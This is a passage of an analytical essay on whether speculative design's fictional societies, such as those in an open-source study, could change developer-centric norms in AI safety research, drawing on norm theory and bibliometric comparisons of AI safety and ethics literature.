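# Can speculative design's fictional societies change developer-centric norms in AI safety communities?

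## What is speculative design, and what would it mean to shift a norm?

Speculative design is the practice of making fictional objects, scenarios or societies to provoke reflection and debate rather than to solve a present problem. It took shape at the Royal College of Art in London in the 1990s, and researchers who study how people use computers have since adopted it. Speculative designers show people an invented product or way of life in everyday detail, then ask what they think of it.

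*What If We Work Together?* (Hozhabri Nezhad, Guo and Cheng, 2026) used speculative design to get contributors to open source software (programs whose code anyone may read, change and share) thinking about why their projects sideline designers. It presented them with two fictional societies, Husia and Reetar. Nobody appears to have published a trial of fictional societies in AI safety communities, the overlapping groups in AI companies, nonprofits, universities, governments and online forums that work to prevent serious harm from AI. Any answer about whether the method could work there has to rely on evidence from comparable settings and on argument, so it helps to be exact about what the method promises and what would count as a changed norm.

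### Critical design and design fiction

In *Speculative Everything* (2013), the designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby write that they coined the term "critical design" in the mid-1990s, when they were researchers at the Royal College. They were concerned about a culture that assumed technology was always good and could solve any problem. In their *Critical Design FAQ*, they call the opposite of critical design "affirmative design", which reinforces the status quo. *Speculative Everything* begins with a list contrasting ordinary design, which solves problems and provides answers for consumers, with their own, which finds problems and asks citizens questions. Dunne and Raby did not intend their kind of design to replace the ordinary kind. They objected that designers treat everything as fixable, when many of today's problems can be overcome only by changing values, beliefs and behavior.

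Dunne and Raby place speculative design on a diagram adapted from the futurologist Stuart Candy, in which cones fan out from the present. The probable cone holds what will happen unless something extreme intervenes. The plausible cone holds what could happen, and is where corporate scenario planning takes place. Speculative design works further out, in the cone of the possible, where a scenario must meet two conditions. It must be scientifically possible, and a believable series of events, even an entirely fictional one, must lead to it from today. They leave aside anything beyond that as fantasy, and they dismiss forecasting as "a pointless activity". A last cone marks preferable futures, and they ask for whom these are preferable and who decides, which any professional community could also ask itself.

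Design fiction is a form of speculative design that shows an invented technology in use inside a story world. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling coined the term in 2005 and later defined it as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". A diegetic prototype is an object that works within the story, whether or not it works in reality. A well-known example is the gesture-controlled computer in the film *Minority Report*. The designer Julian Bleecker, whose 2009 essay popularized design fiction, argued that such an object needs only a small part of a world around it because people imagine the rest. *The critical function of design fiction* (Bleecker, 2024) emphasizes that the speculation should be grounded, taking the form of things people can relate to, perhaps even mundane things.

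### From an invented tooth to critical reflection

In 2001 James Auger and Jimmy Loizeau announced the Audio Tooth Implant, a chip that would sit in a tooth, pick up a radio signal and send it to the inner ear as vibrations through the jawbone. The product did not exist. The announcement relied on a sculpted model tooth, a technical explanation from scientists at a telecommunications company, an invented firm in Cambridge and a publicity film, as Auger (2010) recounts in *Alternative Presents and Speculative Futures*. The press ran the story without asking for further proof. *Time* magazine called the implant one of the coolest inventions of 2002, having discussed only the photograph fee with the designers.

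The tooth worked partly because it belonged to a world the audience recognized. *Speculative design* (Auger, 2013) calls the means by which designers engage their audience the "perceptual bridge". Velcro City's *contract/bridge*, a blog post that closely summarizes the article, quotes its reasoning that an audience will not relate to a concept that strays too far into an implausible future. The implant built on the familiar trends of shrinking electronics and spreading mobile phones, and on an urban myth about dental fillings that pick up radio stations. The designers chose a tooth because it required the least invasive surgery, so people could weigh minor surgery against a benefit and half imagine saying yes. Dunne and Raby warn that people dismiss a proposal as art if it is too weird, but also that they absorb it effortlessly if it is too normal.

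Against that recognizable background, the designer makes something familiar look strange so that people notice the assumptions behind it. This is defamiliarization, a term from Victor Shklovsky's 1917 essay on literary technique. *Making by Making Strange* (Bell, Blythe and Sengers, 2005) argues for using it in technology design, and one of its best examples comes from anthropology. In 1956 Horace Miner described the Nacirema, a people who believe the human body is ugly and prone to disease, and who keep a shrine in every house for rituals to prevent both. "Nacirema" is "American" backwards, and the shrine is the bathroom. A reader who realizes this briefly sees the bathroom as an outsider would, without learning any new facts about it. The tooth makes the telephone strange in a similar way, by moving it inside the body.

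Bell and colleagues say explicitly that defamiliarization is not a scientific method. An invented viewpoint can be wrong about history or real users and still help designers see their own practice in a new way. A strong reaction to a fictional society is therefore evidence about the person who reacts, but hardly any evidence about whether such a society would work.

The strangeness is supposed to cause surprise, and the surprise is supposed to cause critical reflection, which means becoming aware of an assumption one had been acting on, so that one can choose whether to keep it. *Reflective Design* (Sengers, Boehner and colleagues, 2005) takes the link between surprise and reflection from research on skilled practitioners, who act out of habit until something unexpected interrupts them and they have to work out what to do next. The paper proposes creating such interruptions on purpose. The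 tooth did interrupt a cardiologist at Stanford, who sent the designers two pages on the "immense social harm" it would do. The letter shows engagement, but it is weaker evidence of critical reflection, which would require the cardiologist to have reconsidered one of their own assumptions.

Any of these links can fail. Sengers and colleagues note that people may miss the irony of a critical design and dismiss it as ridiculous, or even cite it in support of the values it was meant to question. Audiences can also find meaning in details that the designers didn't intend to be meaningful. *Speculative Design and the Future of an Ageing Population* (Voss, Revell and Pickard, 2015) describes three workshops for the UK government built around pictures of life in 2040. The designers had left people out of the pictures to avoid stereotypes, and every group complained that the scenes felt empty, perhaps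 even under some sinister control. A transport scene set in the north of England had no rain because rain is hard to render, but its absence led participants to discuss climate change. A robot repair shop did have the effect the designers wanted, because it reminded a participant of the appliance shops in Swansea.

Designers disagree about whether the audience should know that a design is fictional. Auger prefers the object to pass as real because he thinks labelling it "fiction" makes it harmless. Vistisen and Jensen (2018), in *Designers as Fans*, interpret Sterling's definition as proposing change without tricking anyone into believing the fiction, and Voss and colleagues told participants at the outset that their pictures were not predictions. Fictional societies such as Husia and Reetar have to be presented openly as fiction, since nobody would believe they were real. They are also closer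 to what Auger calls an "alternative present", in which a different ideology directs the technology, than to a product from the near future.

Speculative design is meant to raise awareness and prompt debate, not to produce correct answers or forecasts that events could confirm. Dunne and Raby rarely build scenarios about how things should be, because they find that didactic. It is harder to say whether such openness is still a virtue when the subject is catastrophe. They do hope for more than talk, and they list the idea that critical design cannot change anything among the misconceptions about it. But the support for that hope is thin. Voss and colleagues cite a 2006 project in Hawaii that involved 600 people in staged scenes from possible futures, after which 92% of attendees agreed that the experience was thought-provoking and motivated them to act. This is a good result for awareness,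 but a norm consists of more than what individuals say about themselves.

### What a social norm is

A social norm is a rule people follow because they believe that others in their group follow it and expect them to do so. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri set out the standard version of this account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). It has three parts: empirical expectations (what I believe others do), normative expectations (what I believe others expect of me), and a conditional preference to comply if both hold. The condition distinguishes social norms from shared habits and personal moral rules. People carry umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbors do, so carrying an umbrella is not a norm, however common it is. Someone who would refuse to lie even among liars is following a personal moral rule.

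A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let $E_i$ be the share of colleagues who, person $i$ believes, follow the rule, and let $N_i$ be the share who, $i$ believes, think that $i$ ought to follow it. In simplified form, $i$ complies when

$$E_i \geq a_i \quad \text{and} \quad N_i \geq b_i$$

where the thresholds $a_i$ and $b_i$ differ from person to person. Person $i$'s own opinion of the rule appears nowhere in these conditions. It can matter indirectly, since someone who thinks the rule foolish may need to see more colleagues following it before going along.

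Suppose the ten maintainers who decide which changes go into a software project accept any new feature that passes its automated tests, without checking whether users can use it. Each reads about a fictional society, alone, and concludes that the rule is a bad one. But each still believes that the other nine accept features on tests alone and would resent a delay, so $E_i$ and $N_i$ both still equal 1. Even a maintainer who now requires unanimity before complying ($a_i = 1$) believes the others are unanimous, and complies. Each then sees the others comply, which confirms the belief. The rule stays in force although all ten now think it is bad, a state psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

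Now suppose one maintainer publicly holds back a feature until somebody has tried it on users. The other nine each see that only eight of their nine colleagues still follow the rule, so $E_i$ drops to 8/9, and anyone who complied only if everyone else did stops complying. Whether this starts a cascade depends on how the thresholds are distributed. Either way, people changed their behavior because of visible evidence about one another, and private conversion helped only by making them readier to respond to that evidence.

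Sengers and colleagues ran into a similar obstacle in an art museum. They added a channel to the museum's handheld tour guide so that visitors could leave comments beside the curator's. Visitors made limited and rather reserved use of it, and a common explanation was that they did not feel they had anything of value to say. The device now allowed them to speak, but they still took it for granted that experts talk and novices listen. (Some of this may have been plain shyness, which is not a norm.)

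A norm shifts when enough people change their beliefs about what their colleagues do and expect, and act differently as a result. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people what they think their colleagues do and would approve of, and then observe how those people act. A new opinion voiced in an interview does not show that a norm has shifted.

### "Developer-centric" in open source and in AI safety

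Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues attribute the poor usability of much open source software to a shortage of design expertise and a "developer-centric mindset". Projects put technical functions ahead of user experience. The shared tools for tracking changes and reporting bugs suit programmers but confuse many designers. On the forums the researchers studied, designers complained that developers saw no use for them or thought they could do the design themselves. The researchers do not blame only developers, since they also found designers who knew little about open source or feared losing the rights to their work.

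"Mindset" is a looser word than "norm". A developer-centric norm gives priority to the problems, evidence and authority of those who build a system over those who use it or live with its effects. Some open-source practice fits that description, for instance if maintainers skip usability checks because they expect other maintainers to be impatient with them. But a project that neglects design because no designer has ever joined is short of staff, and reflecting on norms would not fix that.

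In AI safety, the phrase could mean at least three things, one for each part of the definition. First, it could be about which problems count. Researchers would study the AI model itself, looking for danger in what it does or contains, and pay less attention to the company that sells it, the workplace that adopts it or the people it affects. The norm would then be an expectation that serious safety work is work on models.

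The norm could instead be to prefer automated tests as evidence. A score on a fixed set of prompts, which anyone can rerun, would then carry more weight with colleagues than interviews with nurses who use the system on a ward. But researchers might also rely on automated tests because they are cheap and easy to compare. A researcher who uses them only for that reason, and would do so whatever colleagues thought, is not following a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

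Or it could be about authority. The company that trains a model would decide how much risk is acceptable and when to release, while everyone else advises. Norms may then matter less than other sources of that authority. A company decides partly because it owns the model and the law lets it, and it would keep deciding even if every safety researcher came to think it should not.

This analogy between open source and AI safety needs testing before anyone builds a fictional society on it. We would need evidence of how far the three meanings describe actual safety work. The parallel is also loose in places. In open source, the outsiders are an identifiable group, designers, and many of them want to join. In AI safety, the outsiders might be social scientists, users, governments or the general public, who want different things. Many safety researchers build no AI products themselves, and some entered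 the field to check the companies that do. The priority on models may also be correct. If the worst dangers arise inside the model, researchers have good reason to study it, whatever their peers expect. One way to start separating norms from independent reasons is to ask researchers whether they would still work as they do if their colleagues stopped, and stopped expecting it of them. Those who would continue have their own reasons, and a fictional society would have to engage with those reasons.

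## What did the open source study do, and what did it show?

Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues based Husia and Reetar on complaints from online forums. In November 2023 they searched r/opensource, a general forum on Reddit, for posts about design, and collected everything in the "design lounge" of Open Source Design, a forum aimed at designers. They kept the posts that touched on designers' involvement in projects, which left 65 posts and 652 comments. They included the designers' forum because they suspected that a general forum might reproduce the dynamics that keep designers out of open source.

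They read these threads to find out what attracts designers to open source and what puts them off. Designers wanted to make the software easier to use. Some also wanted a stronger portfolio, and others wanted to repay a community whose free tools they had learned on. The obstacles included the dismissive developers and copyright worries described earlier. Design work also fit poorly with the way open source projects grow, through small contributions from many people. One designer objected that design is "hard to split up in parts which you patch together". Designers and developers also had trouble finding one another.

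### Turning complaints into societies

The designers contributed both to repay a community, a collective motive, and to build a portfolio, a personal one. Earlier research had found a similar mixture among developers. So the researchers took each motive to an extreme and built a fictional society around it. Husia is entirely collectivist and Reetar entirely individualist. Both depend on designers, for opposite reasons, and each has its own answer to every complaint from the forums.

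| Complaint on the forums | Husia | Reetar |
|---|---|---|
| Projects undervalue designers and their work | People value design because it makes products that help everyone | People value design because a bad product costs its makers reputation |
| Designers and developers get little help working together | People collaborate because togetherness is a basic value | People collaborate to spread the risk of failure |
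| Openness conflicts with how designers value their own work | Products are open so that more people can use them | Products are open because the original maker and later improvers can both earn points |
| Designers do not know how open source works | A "Central Board" introduces newcomers to projects and matches them with tasks | A platform called Aplat records each project's goals, plans and risks for newcomers to read |

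In Husia, people know one another by name and face, and nobody keeps track of who came up with an idea. A storyboard follows Fiona, a recent design graduate, into the Hive, the building where Husians make software. The Central Board shows her which projects are short of designers, and she picks one in health care. She works in the project's room, where smart walls store the history of the design and the code. When she redesigns a landing page, the system warns her not to use red and green to tell buttons apart, because 67 percent of the reported users are colorblind. The new design's purpose stays on display while a developer checks whether the design is feasible.

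On Reetar, people gain or lose reputation points depending on how others react to what they make, and they can permanently lose points for a single mistake. Their parents' status determines how many points they are born with. Someone who works alone takes the full gain or loss, so cautious people join groups. The storyboard follows Alex, a new developer with few points, who waits to be paired with a designer of similarly low standing. Alex worries that the designer's ideas are not feasible, the designer insists that users need them, and they compromise because both have points at stake. On Aplat, development cannot start until designers have produced sketches.

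The researchers say the hard part was balancing fiction and familiarity. They paired problems that contributors would recognize with extreme solutions. Newcomers to real projects rarely get clear guidance, so Husia has a board that leads them through every step. People who run real projects can neglect design with few consequences for themselves, so in Reetar neglecting it is dangerous. The researchers also avoided simply copying the best current industry practice.

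An early draft presented one society as ideal and the other as dystopian. The researchers rewrote both in neutral language, gave each good and bad sides, and cut unnecessary details. They reasoned that every way of working together has trade-offs. Open source, for example, has no reliable way to credit designers. Reetar's points solve that problem but may leave people negotiating over credit when they should be collaborating, while Husia abolishes personal credit and leaves open why anyone would work hard. The rewrite also has a benefit the researchers don't spell out. If readers can tell which society the writer prefers, they can simply agree, and the interview then mostly records whether they noticed the writer's preference.

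The rewrite did not make the societies equally appealing. Reetar's text still describes permanent losses and stressful user tests, while Husia's drawbacks are easier to miss. In Husia, an intelligent system keeps a profile of every worker, and children grow up on a path toward a profession that suits their abilities. Still, one designer objected that Husia's single platform for everyone would have too much control and could exploit its users, and a developer complained that it was unclear who was in charge of each project.

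### Twelve interviews

The researchers recruited seven designers and five developers through open source forums, LinkedIn and referrals. Eight of the twelve had contributed to open source for more than three years. The researchers met with each participant individually on a video call of about two hours.

Each call began with a short interview about the participant's role, values and current approach to design. The participant then read a description of one society and answered questions about how its features might help or harm open source design and how its values compared with their own. Next, they watched the storyboard as a narrated video and answered more questions about tools and ways of contributing. After a ten-minute break, they repeated these steps for the other society. The researchers varied which society came first, separately among designers and developers, so that tiredness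 would not always affect the same one.

The researchers analyzed the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers label recurring ideas, group the labels into themes over several rounds, and accept that their own perspective shapes the result. They identified three themes, which were the values behind open source, the barriers to design, and possible actions.

One designer, reflecting on Reetar, described a vicious cycle. Developers assume that designers won't stay because they don't touch the code, so they leave designers out of important discussions. The designers then leave, which confirms the assumption. This resembles the self-confirming beliefs that can sustain a social norm, though the designer didn't draw on any theory of norms. Another designer questioned whether open source is really open, since a user may have to compile the program, search through forums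 and run a particular operating system.

Many other remarks were requests for tools. One designer wanted to propose changes to design files and merge them with a click, as programmers do with code. Another wanted developers to be able to select part of a design and see the user research behind it. The researchers had encouraged such requests by putting detailed tools into both societies, because they thought reflection without any thought of action would not lead to meaningful change. They also turned the responses into recommendations, such as labeling easy tasks "good first design issue". Dunne and Raby, by contrast, prefer finding problems to solving them. The study's practical focus probably made it more useful to open source projects, but it also makes it harder to tell whether someone is questioning an assumption or listing features they would like.

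### What happened to merit

The researchers report participants' views on merit from both before and after the fiction. Beforehand, some participants treated merit as a natural part of open source. P10, a designer, said that you earn merit "basically by doing stuff", and people then start to trust you. Afterwards, according to Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues, participants saw meritocracy as more complex. P5, a developer, imagined working 100 hours in a week in Husia and wanted some visible difference from a person who did nothing. P9, a designer, was at first interested in a credit system that would include designers, but after considering Reetar, pointed out that such a metric can become a goal in itself.

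These quotations come from three different people, so they don't show one person changing their mind. P5 was defending individual credit and may have arrived with that view. P9 did change direction during the session, but called the problem "the standard issue" with metrics, which suggests that Reetar reminded P9 of something they already knew. That could still count as critical reflection if P9 had favored credit systems without thinking about the problem. The evidence for P10 is closer to a before-and-after comparison, since P10 responded to Reetar by emphasizing finding intrinsic values over relying on external measures of merit. But a person can consistently believe that contributors earn trust by doing things and that nobody should contribute for the status.

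A clearer case comes from P1, a developer with at most a year's experience. Thinking about people with few reputation points, P1 said "I might judge them without realizing it", compared this to the way developers judge designers, and suggested anonymous feedback to reduce the bias. P1 went from a fictional rule to their own likely behavior, then to a real prejudice and a possible remedy, which is pretty much what speculative designers hope will happen. Unfortunately, a junior contributor probably has little influence over how a project treats its designers.

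### How much credit the fiction deserves

The researchers conclude that speculative design can be "a powerful method to stimulate deep reflections". They argue that the societies were familiar enough to relate to and extreme enough to surprise. They also think that following a designer in one story and a developer in the other helped each group appreciate the other's difficulties. The fiction plausibly helped, since participants kept referring to its details. One designer, arguing that a large foundation needed to back design work, said "We need somebody with big RP!", using the fictional currency to mean real influence.

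But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the fiction from the effects of the interview. Participants spent about two hours on a call about design in open source, and the researchers directly asked them to reflect on their experience and values. They might have had the same thoughts about merit if they had spent that time discussing two real projects with different rules about credit. The opening interview was also short compared with what followed, so participants had much more time to qualify their views afterwards.

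It is also hard to tell how common the reflections were, because the researchers mostly write that "some" or "several" participants expressed a view, without giving counts. The people who invented the societies also interpreted the transcripts, and they acknowledge that the designers at the center of the work reflect their own identities. This is normal in interpretive research, but it would have helped if someone without a stake in Husia and Reetar had looked for participants whom the fiction left unmoved.

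All twelve participants were volunteers, and seven were designers, the group with the grievance. Some participants said that a world that valued designers was closer to what they wanted for open source, so the societies supported an opinion they already held. Only three of the five developers listed maintaining projects among their contributions, and maintainers can decide to wait for a designer. Their quoted remarks are sympathetic. One said that when a designer arrives late and suggests changes, developers may feel that the designer wants to change everything. Another suggested putting one person in charge of a project's design. Neither remark is a commitment to run a project differently, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone had done so.

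Because the interviews were private, all twelve participants could have ended up like the ten maintainers in the earlier example, each disliking a norm they believed their colleagues supported.

Both societies also value designers, because the researchers wanted to explore how designers' work could gain respect. Husia and Reetar therefore differ over credit and ownership but agree on the disputed point, that designers deserve respect, which may be why many of the richest reflections are about credit and openness. No participant encountered a society that sidelines designers and does well, such as one where all the users are programmers who like their software the way it is. A developer who thinks real open source is like this would have found no version of that view to defend or abandon. Such a society would also have required designers to explain what is wrong with an arrangement that works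 for the people in it. As it was, participants could recognize an assumption without having to consider the strongest case for it.

The researchers hoped to learn what participants thought of speculative design itself, but heard little beyond interest and fascination. They attribute this to participants' inexperience with the method, since even the designers in the study mostly solve practical problems in their jobs. They doubt that ordinary open source contributors would start using speculative design on their own, and propose showcases, workshops and toolkits to introduce it.

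Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues acknowledge that they captured immediate reactions, and they call for longer studies of whether such sessions affect designers' engagement and collaboration. They also want a larger and more diverse sample, because their participants came mostly from individualistic cultures and already had experience in open source. Their evidence supports the claim that interested contributors can thoughtfully discuss their community's values when presented with two fictional societies. They have not yet tested their larger initial hope that speculative design could catalyze a shift in the community's mindset.

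### Developers, designers and users in the same group

Two of the three Husia and Reetar researchers had also worked on *Ohhh, He's the Boss!* (Hellman, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), a study that brought the different roles together in eight remote workshops. Six developers, six designers and seven end users took part, in groups of two or three. Each group discussed usability problems and then designed a tool to help all three roles work on them. The facilitator switched off her camera and microphone during the design task. The researchers divided the recordings of this task into 599 episodes and analyzed power in the 391 that consisted of discussion.

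Developers regained some of their usual power over the other roles. In one pair, the developer built a feedback form on their own computer while the end user watched the shared screen. The form asked people whether they were a "developer, user, or tester", although the end user had suggested including designers. In another group, an end user offered an idea and then added, "I'm not a developer, I don't have a clue what I'm saying". Some participants rejected ideas or held back because the tool might be hard to build, although nobody was going to build it.

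All this happened shortly after the same people had discussed developer-centric culture as a problem. Every participant had encountered a project that treated usability as an add-on, and many had just described the consequences to their group. So people can be aware of a norm, discuss it with others, and still follow it within the hour.

The opposite happened in other episodes. In one session, a designer who knew the drawing software well took the lead, and the developer said of their own contribution that there were "probably better ways to do it". In a group without a developer, an end user set the agenda. Control of the tools and relevant experience both seem to have mattered a lot. Hellman and colleagues also report that participants often departed from the usual roles when they showed empathy, became aware of their own assumptions or reasoned aloud. This is better support for the idea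 that reflection changes behavior than anything in the Husia and Reetar interviews, because the researchers could watch what people did next.

The study still offers only limited support. Nobody in these workshops read about a fictional society, and the researchers did not vary how much participants reflected. Deferring to a designer is also easy in a one-off exercise with no software to release. The researchers left out one dimension of power, the way people internalize the rules of the wider community, because participants knew somebody was observing them.

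### Politeness in design fiction workshops

A natural next step would be to combine fiction with group discussion, as *I Beg to Differ* (Cheon, Sher and colleagues, 2019) did with 25 students in five workshops. Each student wrote a "futuristic autobiography", a short story about their own future encounter with a robot shared by their community, and modeled part of it in Play-Doh and wire. In teams of two or three, the students then wrote a joint story and built a joint model. The researchers mixed people from different fields and levels of robotics experience to bring out opposing values.

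The researchers saw only a few open disagreements. They mostly observed "soft conflicts", their term for muted but important disagreements. Students settled practical ones easily. When one pair disagreed about whether a robot should roll on wheels or be able to climb stairs, they gave it a wheeled body and small helpers with legs. Disagreements about values went unresolved and did not make it into the final models. When one student suggested that people might beat up a robot to vent their frustration, a teammate replied "That got dark fast", and the group soon dropped the subject.

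Cheon and colleagues suspect that the freedom to invent anything discouraged criticism, because people may be reluctant to criticize what someone else has imagined. They suggest trying the method with people who have more at stake, such as engineers at robotics companies. Higher stakes could either encourage or discourage criticism, since professionals have more reason to argue about a decision that affects their work, but also more reason to avoid a quarrel with colleagues they will see the next day. The researchers also propose comparing the method with workshops that use no fiction, a comparison the Husia and Reetar study lacked.

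Another weakness of the students' stories was that many of their worlds stayed close to the present, although the students could have imagined almost anything. One student invented a photo-taking drone that would email its pictures in a zip file. The literary scholar Marie-Laure Ryan calls this tendency the principle of minimal departure, meaning that people imagine a fictional world as being as close as possible to the one they know. This is a reason to give participants a finished society, as Hozhabri Nezhad and colleagues did, since people who invent their own may carry the assumption in question into the fiction without noticing. But a finished society reflects its writers' assumptions, as the shared respect for designers in Husia and Reetar shows.

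Haghighi, Jörke and colleagues (2023) worked on a larger scale in *A Workshop-Based Method for Navigating Value Tensions in Collectively Speculated Worlds*. Over seven workshops with 113 people, they developed a way for groups with varying kinds and levels of expertise to examine the ethics of ubiquitous computing, meaning computers embedded in everyday surroundings. They wanted to help designers and technologists take ethical implications into account. Their experience suggests that such workshops are practical with mixed groups, but they may not have a lasting effect on participants.

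### What researchers usually measure

The focus on what happens during a session is easier to understand in light of what researchers use these methods for. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers from the decade to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. More than half of the papers called the method speculative design. The reviewers sorted them by main objective:

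| Main objective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Gather stakeholders' needs and values | 22 |
| Help marginalized groups imagine technological futures | 12 |
| Provoke ethical reflection and critical awareness | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore perceptions and impacts of novel technologies | 5 |

Only ten papers aimed mainly at reflection, and the categories of objectives do not include changing a professional community's norms. Follow-up is essential only when researchers claim to have changed someone, so studies with most of the other objectives can reasonably stop when the session ends. For example, researchers who want to know what older adults expect of a voice assistant that gives health information have their answer once the older adults tell them.

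Barnett and colleagues recorded who wrote the scenarios, who evaluated them (by judging or discussing them), what form they took and how much say participants had. In 21 of the papers, participants had the lowest level of say, doing things like ranking options or giving feedback. They owned the process in only five. The reviewers had no code for whether participants later behaved differently, so the review does not show how many of the 59 research teams checked this.

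One of the reviewed studies shows why the difference matters. Nunes and colleagues examined whether model cards, documents that report how a machine learning model performs on benchmarks, could prompt ethical reflection in the people filling them in. Barnett and colleagues report that participants did deliberate about the ethics of their development decisions, but wrote down only the decisions they considered ethical. An interviewer would have heard their doubts, but a colleague who read the finished card would have seen none of them and would have had no reason to think that anyone's expectations had changed.

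## In what sense are AI safety communities developer-centric?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from comparing AI safety research with AI ethics research. The two fields overlap, but ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety researchers pay more attention to what increasingly capable systems might do, including causing human extinction. Published papers show a lot about which problems each field studies and which evidence it uses. They show less about who holds authority, and very little about whether researchers are following a social norm or doing what they think is best.

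### Which problems count

Silva and Oduro (*Whose Safety?*, 2026) analyzed 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, following definitions they supplied, and identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The share of accepted papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook the share on ethics.

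Three kinds of work made up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as intended). Only 21 papers were mainly about policy and governance. This is roughly what we would expect if researchers thought of safety work as work on models. But some of this pattern follows from the definition of safety research as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, which would mostly pick out papers about those systems.

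The definitions matter even more when comparing how often abstracts mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups. Only 11% of the safety abstracts do, against 78% of the ethics abstracts. Catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility of very large and perhaps irreversible harm, did not count on its own, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could be counted among the 89% that mention no harm to people. Silva and Oduro also assigned papers on social bias in language models to ethics, unless the paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. Even with these caveats, safety abstracts tend to describe what a model does and leave out whom it would hurt. The language model classified 37% of them as describing no harm at all.

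Silva and Oduro state their critical position explicitly. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, they argue that AI cannot be safe while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed, and that the field treats one Western ideal of the human as universal. Their position is a good reason to check their definitions, but it doesn't justify dismissing their counts. They specified in advance which results would contradict their expectations, and a second language model gave the same answer as the first for 85% of papers when classifying whether the abstract mentioned social harm. Some of their measures also depend less on how they sorted the papers. For example, only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

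Their sample leaves out workshops, preprints (papers posted before peer review) and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) cover some of this research in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, where their 1,780 safety papers include preprints from 35 prominent labs and researchers. They found that safety researchers mainly study the technical capabilities of models, and that methods for involving affected people in the research are almost entirely absent. Safety and ethics researchers both worry about unreliable benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and weak governance, but ethics researchers tend to ask who is accountable for a system, while safety researchers tend to ask whether it is technically robust.

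*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), suggests that many safety researchers would probably count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. In practice, though, many reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes work that does not use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject both restrictions and argue that a field's boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts policymakers consult.

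The restriction to engineering methods is closer to being developer-centric than the restriction to catastrophic risk. A philosopher who argues that advanced AI systems might seek power is working on catastrophic risk without building or testing anything. So a community can care mostly about catastrophe and still take many kinds of people and arguments seriously. A researcher could also start caring about everyday harms while still trusting only automated tests. Anyone questioning developer-centric norms would need to know which restriction they want to question.

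### The divide between safety and ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined their safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers and had a language model score how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it brought the two together. They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. The scores can only show that a paper doesn't discuss the tensions between the fields, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to do so. The omission need not be deliberate, since someone testing whether a model can withstand misleading inputs has little reason to bring up algorithmic management in the workplace.

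The neglect is also mutual. About 40% of the safety papers mention ethics research at least in passing, while 25% of the ethics papers mention safety research. Few papers reject the other field's framing outright, but ethics papers do so more often (1.5%, compared with 0.3% of safety papers). These figures give little support to the idea that safety researchers are excluding ethics researchers who are trying to join them.

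Co-authorship shows a similar separation. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Safety and ethics authors were also somewhat less connected than chance would predict. Chains of up to five co-authorships linked 16.9% of safety-ethics author pairs, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

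Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the fields depend on a few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 86% with shuffled labels, so it mostly reflects the general structure of co-authorship networks. About half of the authors with at least two papers had also used keywords from both fields, so the fields seem less separate than the headline figure suggests.

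Some of the separation is a matter of convenience. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me". The article also reports complaints from academic language researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Those academics are technical people too, so a community can be insular without simply separating builders from everyone else.

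Working with ethics researchers is an imperfect test of whether a safety researcher is developer-centric, because a safety researcher could co-author with them for years without hearing from any users. Silva and Oduro found that about two-thirds of ethics papers appear at the same kinds of machine learning and language conferences that publish safety papers. Only about a tenth of ethics papers include a study of people.

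### Which evidence counts

The case for a developer-centric preference is stronger when it comes to evidence. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence in each abstract, and a paper could fall into several categories:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
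| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Almost all of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, but so do more than two-thirds of the ethics papers. Part of the difference could come from where the papers were published. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, compared with 66% of the ethics papers. Authors there may use metrics because reviewers expect them. Comparing safety and ethics papers from the same conferences would help separate the influence of the field from that of the conference.

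*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 32 were technical researchers, who mainly work on models, code, mathematics or automated tests. Another 26 were "sociotechnical" researchers, from fields such as psychology and social science, who study AI together with the people around it. The rest worked on governance or philosophy.

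Respondents read four scenarios: programmers losing their skills, smaller languages dying out, AI tools making biased decisions, and human extinction. For each scenario, they rated the usefulness of several methods on a five-point scale. Some of the methods involved human participants. For extinction, those were bringing in expert red-teamers and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI systems. The methods without participants were studying the model's internal workings and running computational tests for misaligned values.

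Bo and colleagues subtracted the ratings for non-human methods from the ratings for human methods, then estimated how this gap varied. Their estimates amount to

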